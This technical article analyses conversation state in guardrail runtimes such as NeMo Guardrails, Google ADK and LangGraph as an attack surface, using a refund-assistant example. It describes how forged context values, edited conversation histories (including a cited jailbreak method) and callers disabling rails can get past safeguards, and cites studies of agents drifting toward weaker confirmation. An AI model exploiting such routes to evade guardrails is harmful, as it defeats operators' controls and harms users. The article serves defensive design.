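# Shared conversational state as an attack surface in stateful guardrail runtimes

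## What a stateful guardrail runtime is and what it remembers

A guardrail runtime is software that sits between a language model, its users and the tools it can call. It applies rules, called *rails*, to their messages and actions, and can block, change or redirect them. A typical example is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source Python package from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, it intercepts inputs and outputs, applies safety checks, and blocks or modifies content according to policy.

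NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five points where a rail can act: the user's message before the model receives it, documents that the system retrieves from a knowledge base, the course of the dialogue, tool calls with their arguments and results, and the model's reply. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a rail on the user's message can refuse it or alter it, for instance to mask personal data.

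### One message or the whole conversation

The simplest rail is stateless. It takes one message, returns a verdict and keeps nothing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a service that applications can use this way, once per turn (one user message together with the system's processing and reply). The application submits text and receives a number between 0 and 1 for each safety check. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* states that the service blocks nothing by itself, so the application has to choose the threshold and the response.

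A check can also be stateless by accident. The bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, filed for the web publishing system Drupal, describes two plugins that received the full chat history but examined only the final message. They gave no warning that they had skipped the rest.

A stateful rail works on the current message plus whatever the runtime has kept. NVIDIA's guardrail library has two engines, LLMRails, which maintains conversation state across turns, and IORails, which is faster and stateless. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* lists 78 entry points for built-in rails, of which IORails can run 59. Of the 19 it cannot run, 11 need to read conversation state, so most built-in rails work without memory. The count excludes the dialogue logic that developers write themselves, which IORails does not run.

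The reasons for keeping state are clearest in dialogue logic. An assistant that forgot a login would have to ask for it again at every message. Colang, NVIDIA's language for scripting conversations, lets developers write *flows*, which read events and variables and decide the next step. One flow in NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* greets a user only after a subroutine has checked a variable named `$user_auth` and, if it is not set, asked for authentication. Forms also need state, to track which step the user has reached. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools. ADK's *State* lists a marker for the current step of a booking among the values worth storing. Topic limits need memory because the topic of a message like "and what about the other one?" depends on the message before it.

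Risk can also build up slowly, a case that *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines formally. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score for turn i computed from that turn alone, and let G be a score that also uses the turns before it. Risk has accumulated when the session as a whole breaks a policy, the highest g stays below the per-turn threshold τ, and the highest G reaches the session threshold θ. A user who splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts would produce this pattern.

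The last condition is weaker than it looks because it requires only that some suitable function G exist, and a function that flags every conversation would qualify. A useful scorer must catch these sessions without flagging ordinary ones, so Mishra and colleagues included harmless counterparts on matching topics in their benchmark.

### A refund assistant

For example, an online shop might have an assistant that can pay refunds. Its guardrail runtime stores four *context variables*, which are named values that flows and actions can read or write.

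| Variable | What it holds | The decision that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| `user_auth` | Whether the shop has confirmed the customer's identity | Whether to open the customer's account and orders |
| `refund_limit` | The largest sum the assistant may pay on its own | Whether to pay now or pass the case to staff |
| `order_notes` | Free text that an order-lookup tool returns | Whether the order qualifies for a refund |
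| `risk_score` | A number that rises with suspicious turns | Whether to carry on, ask for a new identity check, or hand the session to a person |

A customer writes to a shop that her lamp arrived broken. The shop's login service confirms her identity, and the runtime sets `user_auth` to true. On the next turn, a tool fetches the order, and a courier's remark about a crushed box is stored in `order_notes`. The model reads the remark and proposes a refund of 40 euros. A flow checks that the amount is below the `refund_limit` of 100 and that `risk_score` is low, then allows the payment.

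That last step did not query the login service again or check who had set the limit. It used the stored values instead, which is why they are stored. The flow therefore behaves the same way whether the "true" in `user_auth` came from the login service or from the customer's own claim that she had already logged in.

### Four kinds of state

*Conversation state* is everything the runtime keeps from one step to the next. In a guardrail runtime, this is usually more than the chat transcript. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* treats the user's message, the model's reply, the result of an action, the retrieval of extra information and the triggering of a guardrail as events in one stream, which the guardrail layer checks for patterns. The courier's remark can therefore sit in the same history as the customer's complaint. Mishra and colleagues point out that systems typically treat earlier messages as trusted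 context, even when a user wrote them.

Named variables like the four above are separate from the conversation history. ADK stores the history as a list of events and the working values as a set of key-value pairs. The difference matters when reconstructing what happened, because a transcript entry normally shows who spoke, while a variable shows only its current value unless the runtime has also recorded its *provenance*, meaning which source the value came from and what it was derived from.

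Verdicts and scores, such as `risk_score`, are another kind of remembered state. The runtime computes these values itself, but they are less safe than they look because it computes them from text supplied by users and tools. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that chooses which model should answer a request. With each response, the router stores its routing decision and the results of the signals behind it, and several copies of the router can share that store. A judgement that one copy made early in a conversation can therefore affect what another copy does later. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for policing groups of agents, has the enforcement layer keep its own record of past decisions and of the sensitive values it has observed. The record stays outside the agents' memory because an agent's account of where a value came from may be incomplete. For example, a phone number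 from a contacts lookup stays marked as contacts-derived, however an agent later describes it.

Finally, some memory outlasts the session. ADK shares a variable across all of one user's sessions if its name starts with `user:`, and across all users of the application if it starts with `app:`. If the shop stored its refund limit under `app:`, one bad write would affect every customer. `app:` values are the widest form of *shared state*, which is any state that more than one flow, turn, session or user can read or write. In Colang, even the ordinary variables of a single conversation are shared state, since every flow can use them.

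Long-lived memory also undermines a common argument that a system is safe. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) observes that if an agent resets after each task, a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough to call it well behaved. That argument fails once stored records can authorise later actions, because the fault may lie in a record from months before. The paper surveys 435 works and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or repairing it.

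Not every runtime holds its own state. IBM's Orchestrate platform limits context values to a single run, so an application that needs them on the next turn has to send them again. The client therefore holds the state between turns and can write to it.

### Who can write, and how far to trust them

Values in conversation state can come from six sources: the developer, the calling application (the program that sends requests to the runtime), the user, the model, the tools and other sessions. A single ranking of these sources may not fit every case.

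Rankings of this sort exist for instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Under that version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. But the authority to give instructions is a poor guide to who should be able to write each variable. A customer may say what she wants from the shop, for example, but her word can't establish her identity.

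*Utility Under Attack* (2026) comes closer to what a runtime needs. In the memory system it describes, every record gets a trust level when someone writes it, and the level depends on the channel. User turns and system configuration count as internal or privileged, while tool output, web content and writes from other agents count as untrusted. A caller may lower the level of its own record but can never raise it above its own standing. For a personal assistant whose user owns the memory, this is sensible. It fits the refund assistant badly, because there the user stands to gain from a wrong value, and the one writer entitled to set `user_auth` is a login service, which is technically a tool. Trust seems to attach to a writer and a variable together, and the six look like this:

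- **The developer** sets the rules and starting values, such as the limit of 100 euros, and deserves the most trust. Mistakes here are still possible.
- **The calling application** deserves trust according to how it delivers a value. IBM lets applications send context in a signed token, and neither a tool nor the ordinary request data can overwrite a value that arrived that way. The same application can also send values without a signature, and those have less behind them.
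- **The user** is the best source on her own wishes and complaints, and no source at all on her permissions.
- **The model** may write too. ADK has a setting that saves an agent's final text straight into a named variable. Such text deserves no more trust than the least trusted thing the model read while producing it.
- **Tools** need sorting field by field. An order total from the shop's database and a remark that a courier typed can arrive in one result.
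- **Other sessions** pass on values whose original writer may be unknown, so a value from one of them deserves only the trust that its original writer would have had.

Of everything that writes to the memory store, the model is the easiest to forget, because its output feels like the system's own. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had already chosen an unsafe action, and wrote that decision into the store as an explicit record. In all 356 runs, the store kept the record as current, with no warning mark. Over the next three steps, default retrieval returned the unsafe conclusion in 96 to 98 per cent of runs. Because the experiment bypassed the store's normal intake process, these figures show how persistent such a record is once stored, but not how often one would be stored.

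### What counts as contamination

*Contamination* occurs when a value from a less trusted source enters state that a later decision treats as trusted. Each value v has a trust level T(v), which is no higher than that of its least trusted source, and each decision d has a required level R(d). The state is contaminated for d if d relies on v, T(v) is below R(d), and no deliberate check, called an *endorsement*, has raised v's level. Contaminating values enter unchecked at *trust boundaries*, the places where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted component.

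On this definition, whether a value is contaminated depends on the decision it is used for. The courier's remark is good evidence about the state of a parcel, but if a number in it ends up as `refund_limit`, it has contaminated the payment decision. Contamination also doesn't depend on whether the value is true. A customer who says she has logged in may be telling the truth, but a `user_auth` set on her word alone is still contaminated. *Utility Under Attack* makes the same distinction for its trust labels, under which an untrusted record can be accurate and an internal one wrong. A developer who types 1,000 instead of 100 has made a mistake but has not contaminated the state.

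Stored state can become unsafe without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in a store that an agent writes for itself, adds that a defence aimed at an adversary does not limit this kind of damage. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied overgeneralisation in ordinary conversations with personal assistants, as when a customer says not to bother confirming each step today and the assistant records this as a standing preference. They ran 24-turn routine conversations on four models and scored the resulting changes to long-term state for weaker confirmation, broader tool use and unchecked autonomy. For comparison, they injected a single item into the same conversations, in four forms. With three of the models, the routine conversations scored within half a point of the worst injected version (5.47 against 5.96 for GPT-5.4,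 for example). With Grok 4.20, the gap was about one point. The score measures risky changes to stored files, not any resulting harm. A model wrote the benchmark conversations, though Xu and colleagues also found the effect in tests seeded with real user interactions.

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* warns that rails that change the input can produce wrong results when they run in parallel, because the outcome depends on which finishes first. This race condition counts as contamination only if the less trusted version is kept, such as a message that the masking rail had not yet cleaned.

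An attack on stored state differs from a model simply obeying a bad message. In *prompt injection*, a model obeys text that it should have treated as data. If a customer's message contains such text and the model promises her a refund in the same reply, a rail on the message or the reply could have stopped it. Suppose instead that the message changes `refund_limit`. Two turns later a polite request arrives, a flow compares the requested amount with the changed limit, and the payment goes out. No model had to be fooled at that point, and a filter on the polite request would have found nothing wrong. Blocking the original message at that stage would not help either, because someone has to find the variable and reset it.

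Prompt injection and contamination overlap in the transcript. If a bad message stays in the history and the model follows it three turns later, the message is both, because by then the transcript is part of the stored state.

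## How variables are stored, shared and read back

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails is detailed enough to trace a value from its entry into the runtime to the decision that depends on it. The package supports two versions of its scripting language, Colang 1.0 and Colang 2.0, which treat variables very differently. This section covers 1.0 first because NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still describes 2.0 as a beta.

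### One turn, event by event

NeMo Guardrails works through a growing list of *events*, which are short records with a type and some data. Each round of processing reads the events so far and adds new ones. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* traces one turn in which a user asks a bot how many people were unemployed in March. The simplified log of this question and its answer has 14 events, only one of which came from the user.

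The runtime records the user's message as an `UtteranceUserActionFinished` event, which holds the raw text. To classify the message, the runtime searches the developer's example messages for the five closest matches, puts them into a prompt with the conversation so far, and asks the language model for a short label, such as "ask about headline numbers". A `UserIntent` event records the label, and flows can respond to it rather than to the user's exact words.

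If one of the developer's flows fits the label, that flow then determines the next step. Otherwise, the model predicts the step, with the five most relevant flows in its prompt as guidance. The step is either something for the bot to say or an *action* to run, which is a function the host application provides, such as a database lookup or a safety check. In the unemployment example, the model predicts that the bot should give a "response about headline numbers".

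To write that response, the runtime first searches its knowledge base. This search produces the only `ContextUpdate` event in the log. A `ContextUpdate` changes the *context*, the conversation's dictionary of names and values, and this one sets `relevant_chunks` to the retrieved text. Another action then generates the reply, and the log ends with a `Listen` event. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v1_0.runtime.runtime*, the engine starts an action, waits for it to finish, posts the result, and keeps processing events until `listen` appears.

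No rail blocks anything in this log, but NVIDIA shows how a developer could add one that does. After the bot answers, a flow runs an action called `check_facts` and stores the resulting score in `$accuracy`. The flow uses only this score to decide whether to keep the answer. If the score is below 0.5, the flow removes the answer and the bot tells the user that it does not know.

Actions can read the context too. NVIDIA's *Action Parameters Reference* explains that an action with a parameter named `context` receives the whole context dictionary, and one with a parameter named `events` receives the complete event history. In one example, a flow sets `$user_preference` and then calls an action without arguments, and the action reads the preference from the context. The line that calls an action therefore may not show a reviewer everything the action depends on.

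Some rules use the event history instead of a variable. A sample action counts the user's messages in the history and returns false once the count exceeds a configurable maximum, 100 by default. It would return false too late if user messages were missing from the history, and too early if there were extra ones.

Actions that run on a separate server are an exception. Unless the developer marks them as system actions, they receive neither the context nor the history, so a check that runs there can use only what the flow passes explicitly. This makes some checks impractical, but it also makes a check's inputs much easier to list.

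When an action finishes, the runtime adds an `InternalSystemActionFinished` event to the history, and the flow can assign the result to a variable such as `$allowed`. Developers have to know what the value means, because a bare "true" could mean that the text passed or that the check found something. Until recently the library could translate true, false and numeric results into decisions through implicit mappings, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list their removal. Rail actions can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform, and the flow has to inspect that decision.

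### Why a wrong value stays

Two equations describe this kind of runtime in general:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), e(t))

d(t) = G(s(t), m(t))

Here s(t) is the conversation state before event t, e(t) is that event, m(t) is the current message and d(t) is a decision, such as whether to pay a refund. F is the state update rule, and G is the set of rails and flows that make the decision. The index t counts events, so t can advance by 14 or more in a single turn while m stays the same.

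NVIDIA's code divides the work in a similar way. In *nemoguardrails.colang.v1_0.runtime.flows*, the function `compute_next_state` takes a state and an event and returns the updated state, while `compute_context` and `compute_next_steps` take a history of events. The two approaches are compatible because applying F to every event in order, from a starting state s(0), yields the current state.

In this design, the language model's answer enters the history as an event, for instance as a `UserIntent`. The function F can therefore be deterministic even though the model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the randomness is in e.

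For a single variable v, the update rule is simple:

- If e(t) writes a value x to v, then v(t+1) = x.
- If e(t) does not write to v, then v(t+1) = v(t).

Most events do not write to a given variable, so its old value carries forward. Suppose event k writes a wrong value w to variable v. Every decision that reads v uses w until a later event writes to v again, and nothing in F rechecks w.

Suppose the shop's refund assistant should have a `refund_limit` of 100 euros, but something changes it to 1,000 on turn 3. The customer then asks for 250 euros on turn 5, 90 on turn 6 and 400 on turn 9. The assistant pays all three. With the correct limit, it would have paid only the 90 euros and passed the two larger requests to staff. Because the 90-euro request is paid under either limit, a tester who tried only small refunds would not notice the error.

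A later write does not always correct a bad value, because the new value may be calculated from the old one. Suppose `risk_score` is 0.6 and the shop hands a session to a person at 0.7. A bad write resets the score to zero. The next suspicious turn correctly adds 0.2, but the score is now 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the shop does not hand the session to a person. Every later addition will also start from the wrong base, even though the proper scoring code makes each of those writes.

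Copies cause a similar problem. If a flow has already used `refund_limit` to compute a variable `auto_refund`, correcting the limit leaves `auto_refund` unchanged. Because a correction is another event, the old write also remains in the history, where any action that reads the event list can still find it. A full repair has to cover everything derived from the bad value, which is hard without a record of which values were derived from which.

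NVIDIA's documented example of a `ContextUpdate` event contains a type and a key-value pair such as `user_name` and "John", but no field for who supplied the name, so an investigator would have to infer the writer from neighbouring events. This is easy in the unemployment log because the update sits between the start and the end of the retrieval action.

### Global variables in Colang 1.0, local ones in Colang 2.0

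A variable's scope, the part of a program in which it is visible, largely determines how many decisions a wrong value can affect. In Colang 1.0, all variables are global. Each conversation has one context, and every flow can read and change everything in it.

This makes scripts short. A subroutine that checks for a login needs no arguments, because it reads `$user_auth` from the context. A flow can set a context value, an action can return one, or the host application can supply one, as NVIDIA assumes for a variable that marks first-time users. Colang 1.0 also has no fixed types, so a variable that held a number can later hold text.

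The drawback is that a name refers to the same variable everywhere in the conversation. If a refund flow and a discount flow both set `$limit`, each will overwrite the other's value, even without an attacker.

Colang 2.0 reverses the default by making each variable local to the flow that defines it, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Variables & Expressions*. A developer can share a variable by declaring it as an output of the flow, which lets the calling flow read its value, or by using the keyword `global`. The manual advises developers to think twice before using `global`, because global variables can be a sign of poor design.

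According to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, Colang 2.0 has no predefined global variables. In Colang 1.0, a flow can always read `$last_user_message`. In Colang 2.0, a flow that needs the user's text waits for the message event and copies the text from it. This takes more code, but the script then shows where the text came from. Colang 2.0 also requires developers to activate flows explicitly, starting from one called `main`, whereas in Colang 1.0 every flow is active by default. With fewer flows active, fewer should be able to write to variables at any moment.

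Making variables local by default can also cause errors. Each flow that uses a global variable must declare it as global. If a developer forgets, the flow gets a local variable with the same name, which hides the shared one. Suppose the shop adds a flow to set `$user_auth` to false after ten idle minutes but omits the declaration. The flow changes only its local variable, and every other flow still sees "true". Local scoping therefore prevents unwanted writes but can also keep a needed write from reaching the shared variable. For a login flag, losing a needed write may be worse than allowing an unwanted one.

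Local scope mainly protects developers from accidental name conflicts and does not control access to variables. A flow that holds a reference to another flow can reach a dictionary of all that flow's variables, and `$system.state` exposes the state of the entire runtime. NVIDIA warns that changing a flow's internal values can have side effects on how the flow runs.

The manual first says that assigning a list to a second variable does not copy it, then contradicts this by saying that assignment always creates a copy. If two variables refer to the same list, a flow that adds an order to its own list of approved refunds may also change another flow's list. The manual says Colang passes flow parameters by value, which would make them safer.

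### Keeping the history between turns

All of this requires the runtime to still have the earlier events when the next message arrives. NeMo Guardrails offers several ways to keep those events available.

An application can handle storage itself. NVIDIA's *Event-Based API* describes the usual cycle, in which the application loads a user's event history from a database, appends the new message, asks the library for the next events, picks out the bot's replies for the user, and saves the updated history. This gives developers the most control because they can inspect or delete individual events, but they also have to build and secure the database.

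Developers of most chat applications prefer to send a plain list of messages, as they would to a language model. Such a list does not contain the intents that the runtime assigned or the text that it retrieved. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails*, version 0.21.0, shows how the library recovers this information for Colang 1.0 from a cache of event histories. The library finds the longest opening stretch of the message list that it has already processed, reuses the events stored for that stretch, and converts the remaining messages directly into events.

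The developers explain in a comment that recomputing the old events would be resource-intensive and could involve several calls to a language model. Without those events, the model has only the messages, and its predictions are worse, according to another comment.

Reusing events also means reusing their old labels. NVIDIA's sample prompt for labelling a new message includes the earlier messages with their original labels, so a label from the first turn can influence the label on the fifth. The runtime does not recheck the earlier labels. Recomputing them at every turn could correct mistakes, but it could also make a conversation change course for no visible reason, since the model might label an old message differently the second time.

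The comments describe this cache as a stopgap until the library has an explicit *state object*. Colang 2.0 has one. The runtime returns the object after each round of processing, and the application has to pass it back for the next. (The change list for version 0.22.0 includes a breaking fix that NVIDIA summarises as "Reject Colang 2.0 public runtime state", a matter of which callers may supply it.)

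According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.colang.v2_x.runtime.flows*, the object holds a separate context for each flow, a shared context, the actions, and queues of internal and outgoing events. It also records each flow's position in its script, so after a booking flow asks for a date, the runtime can resume it at that point without replaying the conversation.

This precision makes the application responsible for keeping the object. If a caller passes no state to the library's event-processing function, the library starts from a clean one. The application also cannot rebuild the conversation from an ordinary transcript, because Colang 2.0 configurations in version 0.21.0 reject the assistant's earlier messages as input. If the shop's application lost the object, the customer would have to log in again and repeat her complaint, but the failure would be safe as long as the starting values are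 the strict ones.

When something has gone wrong, a stored history can also show which event changed `refund_limit`. If an application keeps only the latest state object, finding that event will probably require separate logs.

### IORails, an engine without conversation state

The most extreme option is to store no variables. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 introduced IORails as an opt-in engine for NVIDIA's own safety checks, including content safety and jailbreak detection. By version 0.24.0, it could run every built-in rail action that does not require Colang's context variables. It reads each configured rail's *manifest*, which declares what the rail needs and does, and calls the rail's action directly, without going through Colang.

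IORails can still run most of the built-in checks on single messages and replies. According to NVIDIA, it supports 31 of the 32 built-in entry points for input, 28 of the 35 for output and none of the 11 for retrieval. The missing output checks mostly appear to need retrieved text or other stored values, for example to test whether a reply agrees with its sources. IORails does not support dialogue flows, custom actions or Colang 2.0.

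In return, IORails can respond faster. It can start generating the model's reply while the input rails are still checking the message, and discard the reply if a rail blocks the message. It can also limit how many requests it handles at once.

"Stateless" means that no state carries over between requests, but rails may still depend on each other within a request, as when one masks a credit card number before another reads the text. If the configuration includes a rail that rewrites text, IORails runs its rails one after the other so that each sees the rewritten version. If the rail rewrites input, IORails also waits for the input rails to finish before it starts generating a reply. With LLMRails, the older stateful engine, developers have to manage more of these dependencies themselves. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* recommends parallel execution for independent rails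 "without shared state dependencies".

For the refund assistant, IORails could screen the customer's message, validate the proposed tool call and check the reply. It could not store her login status or run the custom flow that compares the amount with `refund_limit`. The shop would have to handle both in its own application, where they would need the same protection. Choosing IORails therefore removes one store of trusted values from the runtime but may well create another in the application.

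The recommended entry point, the `Guardrails` class, selects the IORails engine if the configuration allows it and otherwise falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason. Adding a single dialogue flow can therefore move an application from an engine that keeps no conversation state to one that does. A team that relies on statelessness can set `require_iorails=True`, which turns the fallback into an error. IORails also raises an error if a caller requests context variables, except in streaming mode, where it silently ignores the request.

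### How other systems limit scope and lifetime

Other agent platforms handle variables differently, and their documentation tends to be clearer about how long a value lasts than about who should be allowed to set it. IBM's Orchestrate is an exception. IBM's *Sending context to conversations* explains that Python tools and agentic workflows can change custom variables during a *run* (the processing of one message), and that later tools in the same run get the new values. These tools and workflows can't change system variables, such as the user's email address, or signed values. An agent can't read any context variables until the developer turns on access and lists each one by name.

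In Google's ADK, a variable's name determines how long its value lasts. Values with the `user:` and `app:` prefixes are shared across sessions, while `temp:` values disappear once the agent has produced its final output for the current input. The agent shares its `temp:` values with any sub-agents it calls while handling that input. Variables without a prefix belong to the session, and whether their values survive a restart depends on the developer's choice of storage service.

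ADK comes closest to making the equation for F a rule for programmers. Changes to state should always be part of an event, and a function called `append_event` adds that event to the history and applies the changes. This is less convenient than fetching a session object and editing its values directly, but it leaves an audit trail. Code can still make direct edits, but the documentation strongly discourages them because they leave no entry in the history, can collide with other updates, and will probably not reach the database.

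Both platforms also let developers insert stored values into the model's instructions by writing a variable's name in curly braces. This gives state another way to affect G. A flow might compare `refund_limit` with a number, but the model reads whatever text the variable contains as part of its instructions.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, keeps application data separate from the conversation by default. OpenAI's *Context Management* describes how the application creates an object of any kind and passes it to a run, where every tool call and lifecycle hook (a function that runs at a set point in the agent's work) can read or modify it. OpenAI's *上下文管理*, the Chinese edition of the Python manual, states that the SDK does not send this object to the model. A login flag stored there can therefore affect what a tool does without appearing in a prompt. The OpenAI sessions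 feature maintains the conversation history across runs.

LangChain's LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, uses *checkpointers* to save the state of one conversation thread and *stores* to hold data that several threads share. LangChain explains that when an existing thread receives new input, LangGraph combines it with the saved state through *reducers* rather than clearing that state, so an application that needs an empty state has to use a new thread identifier. A reducer is in effect the update rule F for one part of the state. A correct write removes a wrong value if the reducer replaces the old value, but both remain if it appends to a list.

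| System and kind of state | Scope | Lifetime | Permitted writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colang 1.0 variable | All flows in a conversation | The conversation | Any flow, directly or through an action's result, and the host application |
| Colang 2.0 local variable | One flow | That instance of the flow | Normally the flow itself |
| Colang 2.0 global variable | Every flow that declares it | As long as the application passes the state object back | Every flow that declares it |
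| IORails | One request | The request | Rails that rewrite the message or reply |
| Orchestrate context | One run | The run, unless the client resends the value | The client, Python tools and agentic workflows, except for system and signed values |
| ADK `temp:` value | One invocation, including sub-agents | The invocation | Agents, tools and callbacks, through events |
| ADK value without a prefix | One session | The session, and past a restart only with persistent storage | Agents, tools and callbacks, through events |
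| ADK `user:` value | All of one user's sessions | Across sessions, and past a restart only with persistent storage | Agents, tools and callbacks, through events |
| ADK `app:` value | All users of an application | Across sessions, and past a restart only with persistent storage | Agents, tools and callbacks, through events |
| OpenAI Agents SDK context object | One run | The run, or longer if the application reuses the object | The application, tools and hooks |
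| LangGraph checkpointer | One thread | As long as the application keeps the saved thread | New input and the graph's steps, through reducers |
| LangGraph store | Several threads | Beyond any single thread | The application |

The lifetimes in the table describe what each platform does on its own, and an application can easily extend them. IBM's sample code for its web chat saves the entire context returned with a reply and sends it with the next message. IBM intends developers to carry values forward this way, and it works for values that a tool wrote during the run as well as for the client's own. If the shop copied this pattern, a wrong `refund_limit` from one turn would return on the next, even though the platform keeps it for only one run. The shop could instead carry forward only selected variables, such as the customer's language, and fetch the refund limit again each time.

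## State supplied by the calling application

A guardrail runtime receives its requests from another program and usually can't determine who controlled their contents. In one common arrangement, the customer's browser sends a message to the shop's server, which looks up her login and passes both to the runtime. The trust boundary lies between the browser and the server, so `user_auth` originates on the trusted side. In a simpler arrangement, the browser calls the runtime directly. The request has the same fields and format, but the customer's computer fills them in, so she can change any of them, including `user_auth`.

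The same interface can therefore be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another. Hiding a field on the chat page does not protect it, because a user can write a program that sends the same request with different values. Putting the shop's server in between does not help if that server copies the browser's whole request into its own call, because the runtime still receives the customer's values.

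### What a caller can send

NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Library API Server Endpoints Reference* lists what a calling application can include in an HTTP request to the server. Besides the messages, the caller can supply a `context` object with extra values, a `state` object that continues an earlier Colang 1.0 conversation, and a `thread_id` that identifies a conversation stored on the server. The caller can also choose the guardrail configuration and switch groups of rails on or off. One sample request runs a single input check and turns off the output and dialogue rails.

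Developers have good uses for these options. For example, the shop's server might skip the input rails for a message it wrote itself. But if the browser could fill in the same fields, the customer could choose which rules applied to her.

Context values are only as reliable as their source. In NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model*, a sample caller asks for an account balance and supplies a user ID and the account type "premium" as context. If the application's server took the ID from its login service, the ID is as reliable as that service, but an ID sent by a browser is unverified. NVIDIA's sample client also has a placeholder for the API key, with a comment that the guardrails server does not use the key, so the application's operator has to decide by some other means who may call the server.

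According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Server*, a developer must enable cross-origin requests (CORS) for the server to take requests directly from a separate browser-based interface. The setting is off by default, but once it is on, it allows requests from every website unless the developer changes the list of permitted origins. Leaving it off does not provide access control, because browsers enforce CORS rules and a program outside a browser can ignore them.

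A developer can also run the library inside a Python program, without the HTTP server. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails* shows a message list that mixes user and assistant messages with context values and events. A program that builds such a list from browser data should therefore take only the user's text from that data and assign the role itself.

### The change in NeMo Guardrails 0.22.0

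A runtime that resumes a conversation from a Colang 2.0 state object relies on everything in it. Version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails stopped accepting this object through the public interface. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), which reproduces the change list, gives the release date as 22 May 2026. NVIDIA listed the change under bug fixes, marked it as breaking and gave no reason. A team that read only the release notes could have missed it, because the only breaking change they describe for 0.22.0 concerns a work queue.

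The HTTP server now returns an error if a request for a Colang 2.0 configuration contains a state object or a `thread_id`, and its replies no longer include a state object. HTTP callers therefore can't resume a Colang 2.0 conversation with its flows intact. NVIDIA refers developers who need to do this to the "trusted in-process Python API", where a program passes a live state object within its own process.

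The closest thing to an explanation of the change in NVIDIA's documentation is the word "trusted", which covers a program that runs the library itself but not HTTP callers. The documentation gives no account of what prompted the change, which may have been a reported flaw, a design review or something else.

Colang 1.0 callers can still send a state object over HTTP, as long as it is empty or contains a list of events. Colang 1.0 works out its variables from the event history, so changing that list can change the variables. The developer should therefore control the program that stores the list between turns.

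Some of NVIDIA's other documentation doesn't reflect the change. *Chat with Guardrailed Model* still tells HTTP callers to return the state object "in subsequent requests to resume", without mentioning the Colang version. This remains correct for 1.0, but a 2.0 caller no longer receives an object to return. NVIDIA's overview of Colang 2.0 also says that the object "needs to be passed back", but under the heading "Python API", where the instruction still holds. A later NVIDIA code reference, *nemoguardrails.server.api*, contains a to-do note about adding support for an explicit state object to the chat endpoint.

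A developer who needs Colang 2.0 over HTTP might write a small server around the Python interface. If that server accepted state objects from browsers, it would undo the restriction, because the call to the library would come from within its own process.

NVIDIA restricted the HTTP interface further in version 0.24.0. The chat endpoint now rejects internal event messages and unexpected fields before it loads a configuration or runs an action. The endpoint for checking messages no longer accepts a configuration written into the request, so a caller can only use one that the server has loaded. However, the chat endpoint still accepts context messages.

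### Altered conversation history

A caller can change the conversation history a system uses without a special state object, because many language model services store nothing between requests and require the client to send the whole conversation each time. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) reports that a client could exploit this by altering the history, which led models to produce material they would normally refuse.

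Microsoft listed 20 models in its evaluation, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and tested them on tasks such as writing ransomware or a phone scam. It tried each task up to five times per model, checked the outputs by hand, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. Microsoft reported that the method worked against most leading systems. The scoring shows what a persistent client can achieve, but not how often a single attempt succeeds. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may resist better. But better training can't fully solve the problem, because a model without its own record of the conversation can't check the history it is given.

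Microsoft recommends that providers sign each conversation history with a secret key and check the signature when the history comes back, or keep a limited amount of conversation state on their own servers. It says ChatGPT and its own Copilot are not susceptible because they store the history themselves. Filters on inputs and outputs add further protection. The problem is harder to fix for open models, since anyone who runs a model on their own machine controls everything it reads.

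An altered history can cause errors in the rails as well as the model, and omitting messages may be enough to do it. Suppose the shop recalculates `risk_score` from the transcript on every turn. If the client omits the most suspicious messages, the score falls, even though every remaining message is genuine. A content filter would not help, because the text that should have raised the score is missing.

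Unverified histories also seem to occur on live websites. *Conversation History Is a Trust Boundary, Not a Text Blob*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, cites research on eight chatbot plugins, used on roughly 8,000 sites, that did not verify the integrity of their conversation histories. Forging earlier turns made attackers three to eight times as successful at causing unintended behaviour. These figures are second-hand, but website plugins are a useful example because the client is usually a visitor's browser.

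### How web developers dealt with the same problem

Web developers faced this problem long before chatbots. HTTP treats each request as independent, so some early online shops kept a visitor's basket, and sometimes the prices, in hidden form fields or cookies that the browser sent back and the visitor could edit.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws from the US non-profit MITRE, lists this flaw as CWE-642, external control of critical state data. In MITRE's example, an application checks a user's login and then stores the result in a cookie as "authenticated=true", but anyone could create that cookie. The shop has the same flaw if a browser can set `user_auth` in the `context` field. MITRE's definition also covers files and database records that an unauthorised person can change. MITRE advises keeping such data on the server, and protecting it with encryption and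 an integrity check if it has to go to the client.

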